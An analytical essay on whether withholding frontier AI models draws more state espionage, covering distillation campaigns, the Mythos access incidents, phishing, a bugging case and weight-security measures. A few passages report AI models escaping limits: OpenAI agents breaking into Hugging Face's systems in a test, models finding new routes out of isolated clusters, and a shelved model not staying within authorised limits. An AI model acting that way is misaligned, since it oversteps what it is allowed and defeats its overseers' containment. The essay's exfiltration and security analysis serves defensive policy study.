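The average cost of a successful theft is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. In the earlier invented example, a standard operation cost $10 million and had a 10% chance of success, which works out to $100 million per stolen model. If a training run costs $1 billion, stealing the model costs a tenth as much as rebuilding it. To make stealing cost more than rebuilding, the developer would have to reduce the operation's chance of success below 1%. A top-priority operation that costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of success works out to $2 billion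 per stolen model, twice the cost of rebuilding.

This comparison leaves out time. A state might pay more to steal a model than to rebuild it if stealing it meant getting it seven months sooner. Rebuilding may also cost more when the developer withholds the model, because rivals can't train on its answers. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate how much training on another model's answers helps. He points out that even if DeepSeek based its R1 model partly on OpenAI's o1, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

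Brundage doubts that developers can realistically protect most of their algorithmic secrets, because they are too easy to memorize. So if his plan kept spies from the weights, they would have good reason to go after the secrets instead.

### Chinese companies copy and build at the same time

American accounts of distillation suggest that Chinese companies both build their own models and copy American ones, whereas the sceptics treat building as an alternative to copying. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

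Anthropic published much larger figures in September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July and 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July. These add up to about 190 million, almost 12 times the February total. The two counts cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may also have become better at detecting distillation.

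Alibaba's accounts added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on the results. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that more than 3,500 accounts shared this instruction, which let Anthropic attribute them all to one campaign. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training systems and research new model architectures, so it was copying Claude and building its own models as part of the same project.

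The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in their September advisory, calling distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies and judging that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, though OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of V3, but the advisory doesn't explain this.

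The accusations come from American security agencies and from a company that supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't check the account records. Even if the reported numbers of exchanges are all correct, they don't show how much the Chinese models improved, which Just Security says is difficult to measure from outside. Moonshot could not have designed K3's new architecture just by reading Claude's answers, so it clearly does its own research.

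Distillation is attractive partly because it is cheap. Just Security puts the expected cost to the companies that do it at close to zero, since they have faced no serious legal or commercial penalties. Withholding a model prevents them from distilling it, but one case in Anthropic's September report suggests that they might then turn to the next best model they can reach. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences too difficult and turned to the weaker Opus 4.6.

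Zhipu is a company, so breaking into Anthropic was probably never one of its normal options. A spy agency that lost access to a model might react differently. If Zhipu had asked such an agency for help, Anthropic might not have found out.

Developers can also make a released model less useful to distillers. The American agencies recommend giving suspected distillers altered answers or secretly switching them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The better this works, the less rivals lose when a developer withholds a model, and the less withholding should affect espionage.

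### What a builder wants from a spy

A country that trains its own models may gain more from learning the best developers' methods than from copying one of their models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as many chips to get the same result.

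Stealing the newest methods would remove that handicap. China would still have fewer chips than its American rivals, so it would probably remain behind even with the same methods. Engineers can often apply a method to later models and different chips, whereas they would have to adapt stolen weights to Huawei's hardware. They can also test a method on their own model, without the risk that someone has planted a backdoor in it.

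Some secrets lose their value within weeks because other developers discover them or find something better, so a well-placed informant is more useful than a single break-in.

Releasing a model reveals some of these methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its test results, answers and response times. They also point out that rivals could easily notice the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Brundage notes that DeepSeek's R1 took an approach similar to one OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier. Withholding a model deprives rivals of these clues and of answers they could have trained on, but an employee of the developer could supply what is missing.

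In his forecast, Dean guesses that about 0.5% of the staff with access to a leading American developer's important secrets already pass them on, roughly the rate of spying among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. He expects the share to rise to 1% in 2026, when about 2,000 people would have such access, which would mean around 20 informants.

Stealing secrets can also be very cheap. Dean thinks a fairly amateurish attempt might work, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also rated using human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

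China's preference for building its own models therefore probably shifts its espionage from weights to methods and people. If Beijing expects Chinese companies to catch up within months, it has less reason to risk a top-priority operation for one withheld model. Chinese developers have more reason to want the methods behind that model, and spies can seek those through many low-effort approaches to employees. The increase in espionage is likely to be modest, because spies would want the methods behind a released model too, and a service that already has informants may only need to ask them different questions.

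This holds only as long as China expects to catch up. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese project is just two months behind in August 2027, but its models speed up research tenfold and OpenBrain's speed it up 25-fold, so the gap is likely to grow. Some Chinese officials then want to make a more aggressive attempt to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. If a withheld model sped up research that much, theft could look like the only way to keep up.

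### Russia and North Korea

Neither Russia nor North Korea has a developer near the frontier or enough chips to create one soon, so they can't expect their own companies to match a withheld model within months. Training methods are also worth less to them, although they could sell the methods or pass them to a better-equipped state, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. They could use stolen weights themselves, though only on a small scale.

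*AI 2027* makes a similar forecast about Russia. Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American AI companies, but Russia can do little with them without a major AI project of its own. It also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, because it waited too long and hasn't infiltrated the right places.

A state that can't build a frontier model can download one. Kimi K3 is free to anyone with the chips to run it, so Russia's best alternative to a withheld American model may be only about seven months behind, just as China's is. But Russia depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, or if American developers slowed the Chinese companies by withholding models, Russia would have more reason to steal an American model.

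North Korea has its own reasons to want a stolen model. Its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and its IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. It could use a stolen model to find flaws in cryptocurrency exchanges' software, or sell a copy to another state.

Withholding a model could therefore increase these two countries' interest in the weights more than China's. Either could use a stolen model to break into foreign networks, which takes only a few dozen chips. That use might justify another standard operation, but neither country could run the model at the scale needed to make it worth billions of dollars more than a free Chinese one.

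## What happened when developers withheld models?

Developers have withheld several very capable models. In an early example, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for about nine months because it feared misuse. The cases relevant to state espionage date from 2026. They all attracted publicity, so evidence that withholding had an effect would be a change in spying that began after the developer withheld the model and that a normal release would not have caused.

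### Mythos Preview and the Discord group

After weeks of internal use, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave about 40 companies access. That day, a handful of people Anthropic had not selected also began using it. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a login. The group still had to find the model, which it did by guessing from Anthropic's past practices. It had learned about these from data that other hackers took from Mercor, an AI training start-up, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). The members used Mythos for harmless tasks and not for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.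 They gave screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, which broke the story on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

Withholding Mythos probably caused this intrusion, because people who collect unreleased models have no reason to gain unauthorized access to one that anyone can rent. But the group was evidently looking for such models before Anthropic announced Mythos, and would presumably have gone after another without it. On RAND's scale, the intrusion was close to an amateur attempt with an insider's help. The group could use the model through a contractor's systems, but that access is worth much less to a state than a copy of the weights.

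David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum could get access to the model, China already had access. He offered no evidence of this. He reasoned that thousands of people at the selected companies could probably use the model, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A leak can be likely even if each person is unlikely to cause one. If 4,000 people had access and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of sharing or losing a login (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one did would be 98%.

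But if access leaks that easily, a state needs very little effort to obtain it. The April incident is therefore good evidence that access to a limited release is hard to restrict, but it does little to show that anyone was trying harder than usual to get in.

### The report of Chinese access in June

On Friday 12 June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and Claude Fable 5 to American citizens. Fable 5, released earlier that week, was a version of Mythos for the general public, with guardrails to prevent its use for cybersecurity work. The order would have barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. The company instead withdrew both models from everyone.

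The next day, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. His source was one unnamed person familiar with the matter. It was unclear which organisation had used the model, how it had gained access and how the White House knew.

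Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the restrictions. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave another reason for the order. He said the government had received a warning that Fable 5 could be jailbroken, meaning users could get around its guardrails, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem. A person close to the White House told Semafor that the warning came from Amazon.

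The Verge's *China may have accessed Mythos* reports that Sacks did not mention China and that the White House had not confirmed the suspicion. That article and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) both rely on Semafor for the claim, so the three reports amount to one anonymous source. Anthropic's reply doesn't disprove the claim, because officials could have withheld intelligence from the company.

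The accounts of the April incident do not connect the Discord group with China, and Albergotti does not connect it with the June suspicion about Chinese spies. The two cases may also involve different models. The Discord group used Mythos Preview, whereas the Washington Examiner names Mythos 5, which had only recently come out.

If the suspicion was correct, it would be the best evidence so far that a Chinese group tries to get a model it can't buy. It would still be unclear whether the group worked for a spy agency or for a company that wanted training data. Semafor suggested that China could distil the model, which would require only access to it. Taking over a selected customer's account to do this would be covert work that a normal release makes unnecessary, because distillers can reach a released model through resellers.

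The June case also reverses the usual order of events, because a suspicion of foreign access came first and helped cause a stricter form of withholding. Someone comparing the dates later might see unusual Chinese activity around Anthropic in the same weeks as the withdrawal and conclude that the withdrawal had attracted it.

### What China's spy chief wrote

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Chen listed six major risks from AI, the first being the threat to China's political security from people who use AI to spread rumours and harmful information. He presented the two American models as a danger to critical infrastructure but, as Martin noted, did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

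The article shows that the minister who runs China's main civilian spy agency is paying attention to these models, but it contains no order to steal them. He would be unlikely to hint at such an order in a journal, and he could have written the same text without having given one. The article is therefore almost no evidence of whether withholding has led to more spying.

The article's timing also has an ordinary explanation. A day later, the regulator released an updated version of its AI risk guidance at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week. Days before the article, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. An official in Beijing who read about the group would have had reason to worry about what American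 models can do, including publicly available ones.

Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". This fits the argument that China resents being denied access and might seek it by other means. But nearly all the leading American models are closed-source, including those on general sale, and Anthropic doesn't allow access from China to any of its products. The Five Eyes governments had issued a similar warning in June about what frontier models could do to cyber operations. Security officials seem to react this way to powerful models in general, whether or not the restrictions apply to their country.

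### Phishing before and after the announcement

A Chinese espionage group that Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls TA419 has known operations from before and after the Mythos announcement. In February 2026, about two months before the announcement, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. In July it ran several more campaigns, posing first as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

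Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes a phishing campaign in which the first email contained no link and only invited the target to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report on export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake file-sharing page. The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft's real servers, so the login succeeded and the attackers could keep the session cookie that let them into the account.

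The targets suggest another explanation for the apparent increase from one campaign before the announcement to several after it. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, and told Reuters that this suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone" (Reuters, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*). The targets included experts on regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The group had also been trying to steal passwords from people at think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors since at least 2025.

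The American government had restricted Mythos less than a month before the July campaigns began. China may have wanted to know what Washington would do next. In that case, the limits on Mythos could have contributed to more spying on policy experts without increasing spying on Anthropic.

### The Astra models and the hidden recorder

OpenAI withheld part of one model and all of another in September 2026. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced requests for help with cyber operations. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in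 internal tests.

A foreign state that can get an account can still pay to use most of what GPT-6 Astra does. Its reason to steal the model is therefore narrower than with Mythos, and is mainly to get the cyber functions. No account gives access to GPT-6.1 Astra, but foreign services learned about it from a newspaper report of its faults, which gave them little reason to want it.

The US Department of Justice says the recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room was installed around 28 September, the day of the Wall Street Journal's report. The timing could make this look like the first case of espionage against a developer that had just shelved a model.

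The other dates in the case undermine that reading. Abdulrahman Alfozan is the engineer accused of planting the device, and prosecutors say the OpenAI recordings on his computer date from throughout September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. So the recording apparently began before the public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra. The dates don't rule out a connection, because an employee might have known earlier that the release was in doubt, and the recordings overlap with the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

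He could have heard information in that room that would have been valuable in any month. The complaint describes frequent meetings there about research, product plans, business opportunities and dealings with governments. Prosecutors also say his phone contained photographs of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership".

The OpenAI bugging suspect may have acted to advance his career. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, prosecutors say he exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join. The court filing does not say whether the royal asked him to record anything.

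Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI called the recording device sophisticated and said it had evidence that the accused employee planned to place others around the building. But in November prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, the judge, Alex Tse, granted bail and said there was "no spy story" at that point.

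Neither the indictment of a Russian man in November nor the New York Times investigation of December connects spying with a withheld model.

### Why the cases leave the question open

These cases may be too recent to show an effect, because a serious state operation can take a year or more. An intelligence service that decided in April 2026 to steal Mythos could still have been recruiting people at the end of the year. Quick operations, such as phishing emails and borrowed logins, became visible sooner, but they are the least likely to reach the model's weights.

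The absence of a known theft since April is weak evidence, both for the same reason and because most operations stay secret. Suppose a developer faces five serious attempts a year if it releases a model and ten if it withholds it, and each attempt has a 5% chance of becoming public within the year. The chance of a year without a public case is then 77% if the developer releases the model and 60% if it withholds it. Such a year would thus be only about 1.3 times as likely if withholding had no effect as if it doubled the number of attempts.

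A rise in known attempts would be almost as hard to interpret. A company that has just declared a model too dangerous to sell will watch its networks and staff more closely. If it used to notice 5% of 100 attempts a month and now notices 10%, its count rises from five to ten even though the number of attempts hasn't changed. OpenAI used its own AI models to examine the recorder and work out who had planted it, and a developer without those models might have taken much longer to name a suspect.

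None of these developers had a rival that released an equally capable model at the same time, which could have served as a comparison. Mythos Preview was famous for finding flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Results like that surely drew some of Chen's attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". If he was right, a model on general sale might have attracted the same spies if it had been promoted as heavily.

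### A comparison that would help

The most useful evidence would be a count of intrusion attempts per month at two developers with equally capable models, one of which withholds its model while the other releases it. The count should cover several months before the announcement and several months after it. The rise at the developer that released its model gives an estimate of what would have happened anyway, which one can subtract:

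added attempts = (withholder after − withholder before) − (releaser after − releaser before)

With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Developer | Attempts per month before | Attempts per month after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds its model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Releases its model | 20 | 35 | 15 |

Espionage attempts against the developer that withheld its model rose by 30 a month, but withholding would account for only 15 of those. The other 15 would come from better models, more publicity and the general growth in spying, which affected both developers.

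The two companies would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt. They should exclude automated scans of the whole internet. They should also exclude distillation, because it stops when a developer takes a model off the market, and that drop would hide a rise in hacking. The count would then consist mainly of attempts to enter systems that hold weights or research, and suspicious approaches to the people who work on them.

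They should also count campaigns, because one campaign can produce hundreds of emails. In the invented example, the withholder receives 90 more attempts than expected over six months. If the attempts were independent, the standard error (roughly, the difference that chance alone tends to produce) would be about 27, so an excess of 90 would be convincing. If they came in campaigns of ten, the standard error would be about 87, and chance could easily explain the excess.

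Telling campaigns apart is difficult. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, involving 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI was not sure whether a single organisation was behind them all.

For Mythos, it would be safer to end the "before" period in January 2026. Information about the model leaked in March, and an intelligence service with a source inside Anthropic could have known about it when staff began using it. If the "before" period included those weeks, it would already contain part of the reaction, and the effect would look too small.

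A developer could correct for greater alertness by applying its newest detection methods to its old network logs, which may reveal intrusions that nobody noticed at the time. This works only for traces that the company has kept, so it would miss a conversation in a bar that an engineer never reported.

The comparison also assumes that one developer's decision doesn't affect spying on the other, which may be wrong. If China reassigned spies from OpenAI to Anthropic after the Mythos announcement, attempts against OpenAI would fall, and the formula would overestimate the overall increase. If instead the announcement made China spy harder on every American developer, attempts would rise at both, and the formula would miss much of the effect. Including a third developer with no new model at the time would help reveal the first problem but not the second.

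The greatest obstacle is probably finding a withheld model and a released one that are equally capable, since companies tend to withhold a model when they think nobody else has an equal. Anthropic's models offer a partial substitute. For about two months, only selected customers could use Mythos. Anthropic then sold Fable 5, much the same model with guardrails, for a few days before withdrawing both. Anthropic's logs from April to the summer therefore cover restricted access, a short period of sale and full withdrawal, all at one company.

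A few days are far too short for a spy agency to change its plans, although the senders of phishing emails might react. The withdrawal also coincided with a public quarrel between Anthropic and the White House, and may have followed a Chinese intrusion, so a sharp change in those weeks would at best suggest where to look more closely.

### Who has the figures

The developers hold the most important records, including blocked logins, alerts from the servers that store weights, and staff reports of suspicious contacts. These records can be precise. OpenAI dated the first activity in the July campaign to 1 July and the peaks to 24 and 25 July, and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It shared its findings with the government and with the Frontier Model Forum, a body through which leading developers exchange safety and security information. Developers could share monthly totals of intrusion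 attempts through the same channels.

Companies that host the models or filter email see attacks on many customers at once. They could also count attempted attacks on the selected users of a withheld model, which the developer's own logs would not record.

American agencies can combine reports from several developers. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI covers the distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, so the agencies evidently have some information from before and after the Mythos announcement. They probably know more about hacking and human spying than about distillation, but they have published no comparable figures on either.

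If espionage attempts rose clearly more at the withholding developer than at the other company, that would support the view that withholding attracts espionage, especially if the extra attempts targeted the weights. If the extra attempts were mostly approaches to researchers, that would fit a rival who wants the methods to build its own model. Equal rises at both companies would support the sceptics, because capability and publicity would be enough to explain the increase. A smaller rise at the withholding developer would suggest that withholding a model makes its developer a less attractive target.

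If espionage rose at neither company, it could mean that states were already doing all they could, or that they had little interest in either model. The intruders' methods would help distinguish these explanations, because an intelligence service already doing all it could would be using rare software flaws and well-placed agents against both developers.

Even perfect logs would record only attempts that reached a developer's systems or staff, and a top-priority operation might leave fewer traces than a clumsy phishing campaign. An American agency that had penetrated China's Ministry of State Security could see new orders and staff reassignments directly. If Semafor's source was right about June, some officials in Washington may already have intelligence about Chinese interest in Mythos.

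## If withholding attracts more spying, does more get stolen?

Withholding a model can make spies try harder and still leave the weights safer, because some defences are practical only when the model has no customers.

### Where a withheld model is exposed

To sell a model to millions of people, a developer has to run it on many servers, usually in several data centres and sometimes on other companies' clouds. Each site has its own technicians, suppliers and connections. A model that only staff use can stay at one or two sites.

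Suppose each site has a 3% chance a year of losing the weights (an invented figure), independently of the others. A developer with ten sites then has a 26% chance a year of losing them from at least one, compared with 3% for a developer with one site. The real difference is smaller because the sites run much the same software and share its flaws. Using fewer sites helps most against local dangers, such as a disloyal technician, but it also leaves more in one place. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that the data centres that train frontier models hold weights, algorithms and training data together, so a spy who gets into one may find all three.

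Withholding a model also reduces the amount of data that has to leave the data center. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. A developer can protect them by limiting outgoing data, but it can't set the limit below what its users need. If 1,000 employees each receive 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they need 0.4 megabytes a second. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take 58 days to transfer. A million customers receiving tokens at the same rate would need 400 megabytes a second, enough to transfer the weights in 83 minutes.

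A released model therefore depends more on other defences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a defence meant to increase the time needed to steal a model's weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years.

Withholding a model protects much less against theft through the developer's own staff. Some of them may still use the model, and some still know how the company trained it, so the company's algorithmic secrets are about as exposed as before.

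Outside testers may have access too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk from such testing, including stolen logins and model theft, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The danger depends on what the testers can reach. Some only send the model questions, while others see its weights and training data. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict access because of these risks, which leaves testers without information they need.

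OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), depending on the evaluation. Apollo will also have access to some unreleased models. A small research organisation probably can't defend itself as well as OpenAI can. But developers also let outsiders test models they later release, so withholding a model adds to this exposure only if it leads to longer or deeper testing.

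Giving selected customers access to a model exposes it in a way that keeping it wholly secret doesn't. Contractors are also a risk, as the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview showed.

### Will a developer pay to guard a model it doesn't sell?

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why AI companies spend too little on security. The companies bear only a fraction of the harm a theft would cause, and a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't falls behind them. Withholding a model could make both problems worse, because the company has to pay for security without any revenue from the model.

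OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. The company also reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems.

If a withheld model speeds up research inside the company, the developer has a strong commercial reason to protect it. The developer has less reason to pay attention to a shelved model that nobody uses, but that model is also much easier to protect, since the developer can encrypt the weights and store them on a disconnected drive, or even delete them. The greater risk is that a company loses track of an old model or one of its variants and leaves a copy on an ordinary server.

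Attack Surface AI therefore recommends that developers keep an inventory of their internal models and use an automated process to decide which ones need a full risk assessment. Any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public model would get stronger security by default. Anthropic published such an inventory in February 2026, though it grouped variants under the name of the main model. The proposal is voluntary, and Attack Surface AI reports no sign that the American government would force companies to act.

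### What OpenAI requires before release

OpenAI already accepts that some models need extra protection whether or not it releases them. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

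Attack Surface AI objects that the framework gives little detail about which security measures OpenAI would add, or when. A model could also be more dangerous than any on sale and still fall short of the Critical threshold. Some internal variants might cross that threshold without anyone testing them.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to trigger the duty. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. The company promised better protection and encryption for the weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold 11 days later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed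 that the model had reached the Critical level. The rollout began two days later, so the stricter rules had covered Astra for less than a month before customers could use it.

OpenAI has continued to isolate its research systems. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November it had cut entire training clusters off from the internet, mainly to contain its own models after some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a July test. The isolation also makes the clusters harder for outsiders to reach, but it does little to stop a disloyal employee who works on them.

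The isolation isn't perfect either. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the barriers, and the models found new paths to the internet. OpenAI has good reason to close the paths it knows about, but a state's best hackers might find others.

These measures go beyond the written rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but no replacement seems to have appeared since.

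### What Anthropic has planned

Anthropic publishes its security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap but omits some details that could help attackers. In February 2026 its most powerful models had ASL-3 protection, which is meant to be strong against "most attackers". The definition quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers criminals, employees and corporate spies, but includes state programmes only if they use broad, non-targeted techniques, so it would exclude an intelligence service that singled out Anthropic.

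Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It has also been testing how its staff could work under extreme security, including on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, it doubted that such networks were feasible within the next one to two years (*Previous goals*, 2026).

By October Anthropic had built prototypes to measure how much this would slow its work, and had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems. It had not focused on physical security to match, because it gave priority to other work. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" but gave no date.

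### A draft standard for the highest level

The most demanding proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), comes from the task force that wants to make RAND's top security level, SL5, available to American developers. It describes a network with no connection to the outside, where the weights stay in enclaves that each occupy a single building. Only tested and signed code can run in the enclaves, and important operations need two authorised people. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if other defences fail. AI models that carry out research can run their experiments outside the enclaves, on the wider closed network.

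A developer can't serve the public from a network with no outside connection, so the standard in its current form suits a model that the developer withholds or hasn't released yet. Thiergart and colleagues had such models in mind, since their main example is a company close to automating AI research, which gains more from using its best models for research than from selling them as products.

The standard is a first draft, dated March 2026, and covers only measures that take a long time to prepare. The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but that doesn't commit either company to adopting it. Current AI chips lack some of the protections it requires. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government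 help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a leading state.

Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation. He proposed that the American government first build small secure sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could house models that turned out to be critical only after training, as a withheld model might. Government work on standards is still at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares threats with existing protections and makes basic recommendations, was still a public draft in July.

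### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a state will make one attempt to steal a model's weights, using either a top-priority operation or a standard one. The risk of theft is:

risk = chance of a top-priority operation × its chance of success + chance of a standard operation × its chance of success

If the developer releases the model, the state has a 30% chance of choosing a top-priority operation, which succeeds half the time. Otherwise it uses a standard operation, which succeeds 20% of the time. The total risk of theft is 29% (15% plus 14%). Withholding the model doubles the chance of a top-priority operation to 60%, but may also let the developer harden its defences.

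| Choice | Top-priority operation succeeds | Standard operation succeeds | Total risk | Total risk if top-priority effort is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 50% | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| Withhold, same security | 50% | 20% | 38% | 50% |
| Withhold and harden | 20% | 5% | 14% | 20% |

If security stays the same, withholding the model raises the risk of theft from 29% to 38%. With hardening, the risk falls to 14%, about half the risk after a release, even though the state tries harder. Hardening might push the state towards a top-priority operation, since a standard one would rarely work. But even if the state were certain to make a top-priority effort, the risk would be 20%, still lower than for a released model.

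The last column represents the view that developers are already targeted as hard as possible. If that is right, withholding does no harm to security in this example, and hardening cuts the risk by 30 percentage points. Sceptics who hold this view also have the most reason to worry about theft of the models on sale now.

A developer that expects withholding to attract a state's greatest effort can't rely on defences that work only against standard operations. If it stopped every standard operation but did nothing to hinder a top-priority one, the risk for the withheld model would be 30% (60% of 50%), slightly higher than for the released one.

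Hardening counts as a benefit of withholding only if the developer couldn't do the same for a released model. If the developer could harden a released model just as well, the risk after release would be 9.5%, and withholding would raise it to 14%. Some measures, such as background checks on staff, work for any model, but the developer can disconnect the weights from the internet only if the model has no online customers.

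The result could be different for algorithmic secrets. If hardening didn't protect them at all and the other figures stayed the same, withholding would raise the risk of losing them from 29% to 38%, while lowering the risk of losing the weights to 14%.

### Which kinds of withholding add the most effort?

A secret model does little or nothing to increase spying by an intelligence service that doesn't know it exists. A service with a source inside the company might learn about it, but that service would already be spying there. An announcement reaches every service at once, including those that had shown little interest in the developer. In the worked example, if the hardened model stayed secret, the chance of a top-priority operation might stay at 30%, and the risk would then be 9.5% instead of 14%.

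The risk also depends on how long the developer withholds the model. A delay of a few weeks, like Astra's, is too short for a state to mount a new operation. Over three years, a 14% annual risk adds up to 36%. But rivals will probably match an unchanged model well before then, so years of withholding attract the most extra spying when the developer keeps improving the model or uses it to stay ahead.

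A model that is good at cyberattacks is useful even to states with few chips. Withholding one is likely to lead to more standard operations, perhaps by several countries, and some might target the selected customers instead of the developer. The model's value may fall as those customers use it to repair their software, although a thief could still use it to find flaws in unrepaired programs.

A model that speeds up AI research is useful to fewer states, but it is the most likely reason for a top-priority operation by China. A jump from 30% to 60%, as in the worked example, would still require China to be holding back effort now and to expect that it could use the model despite its chip shortage and doubts about trusting it. China would also have to see no comparable model on sale and expect the American lead to last longer than the operation.

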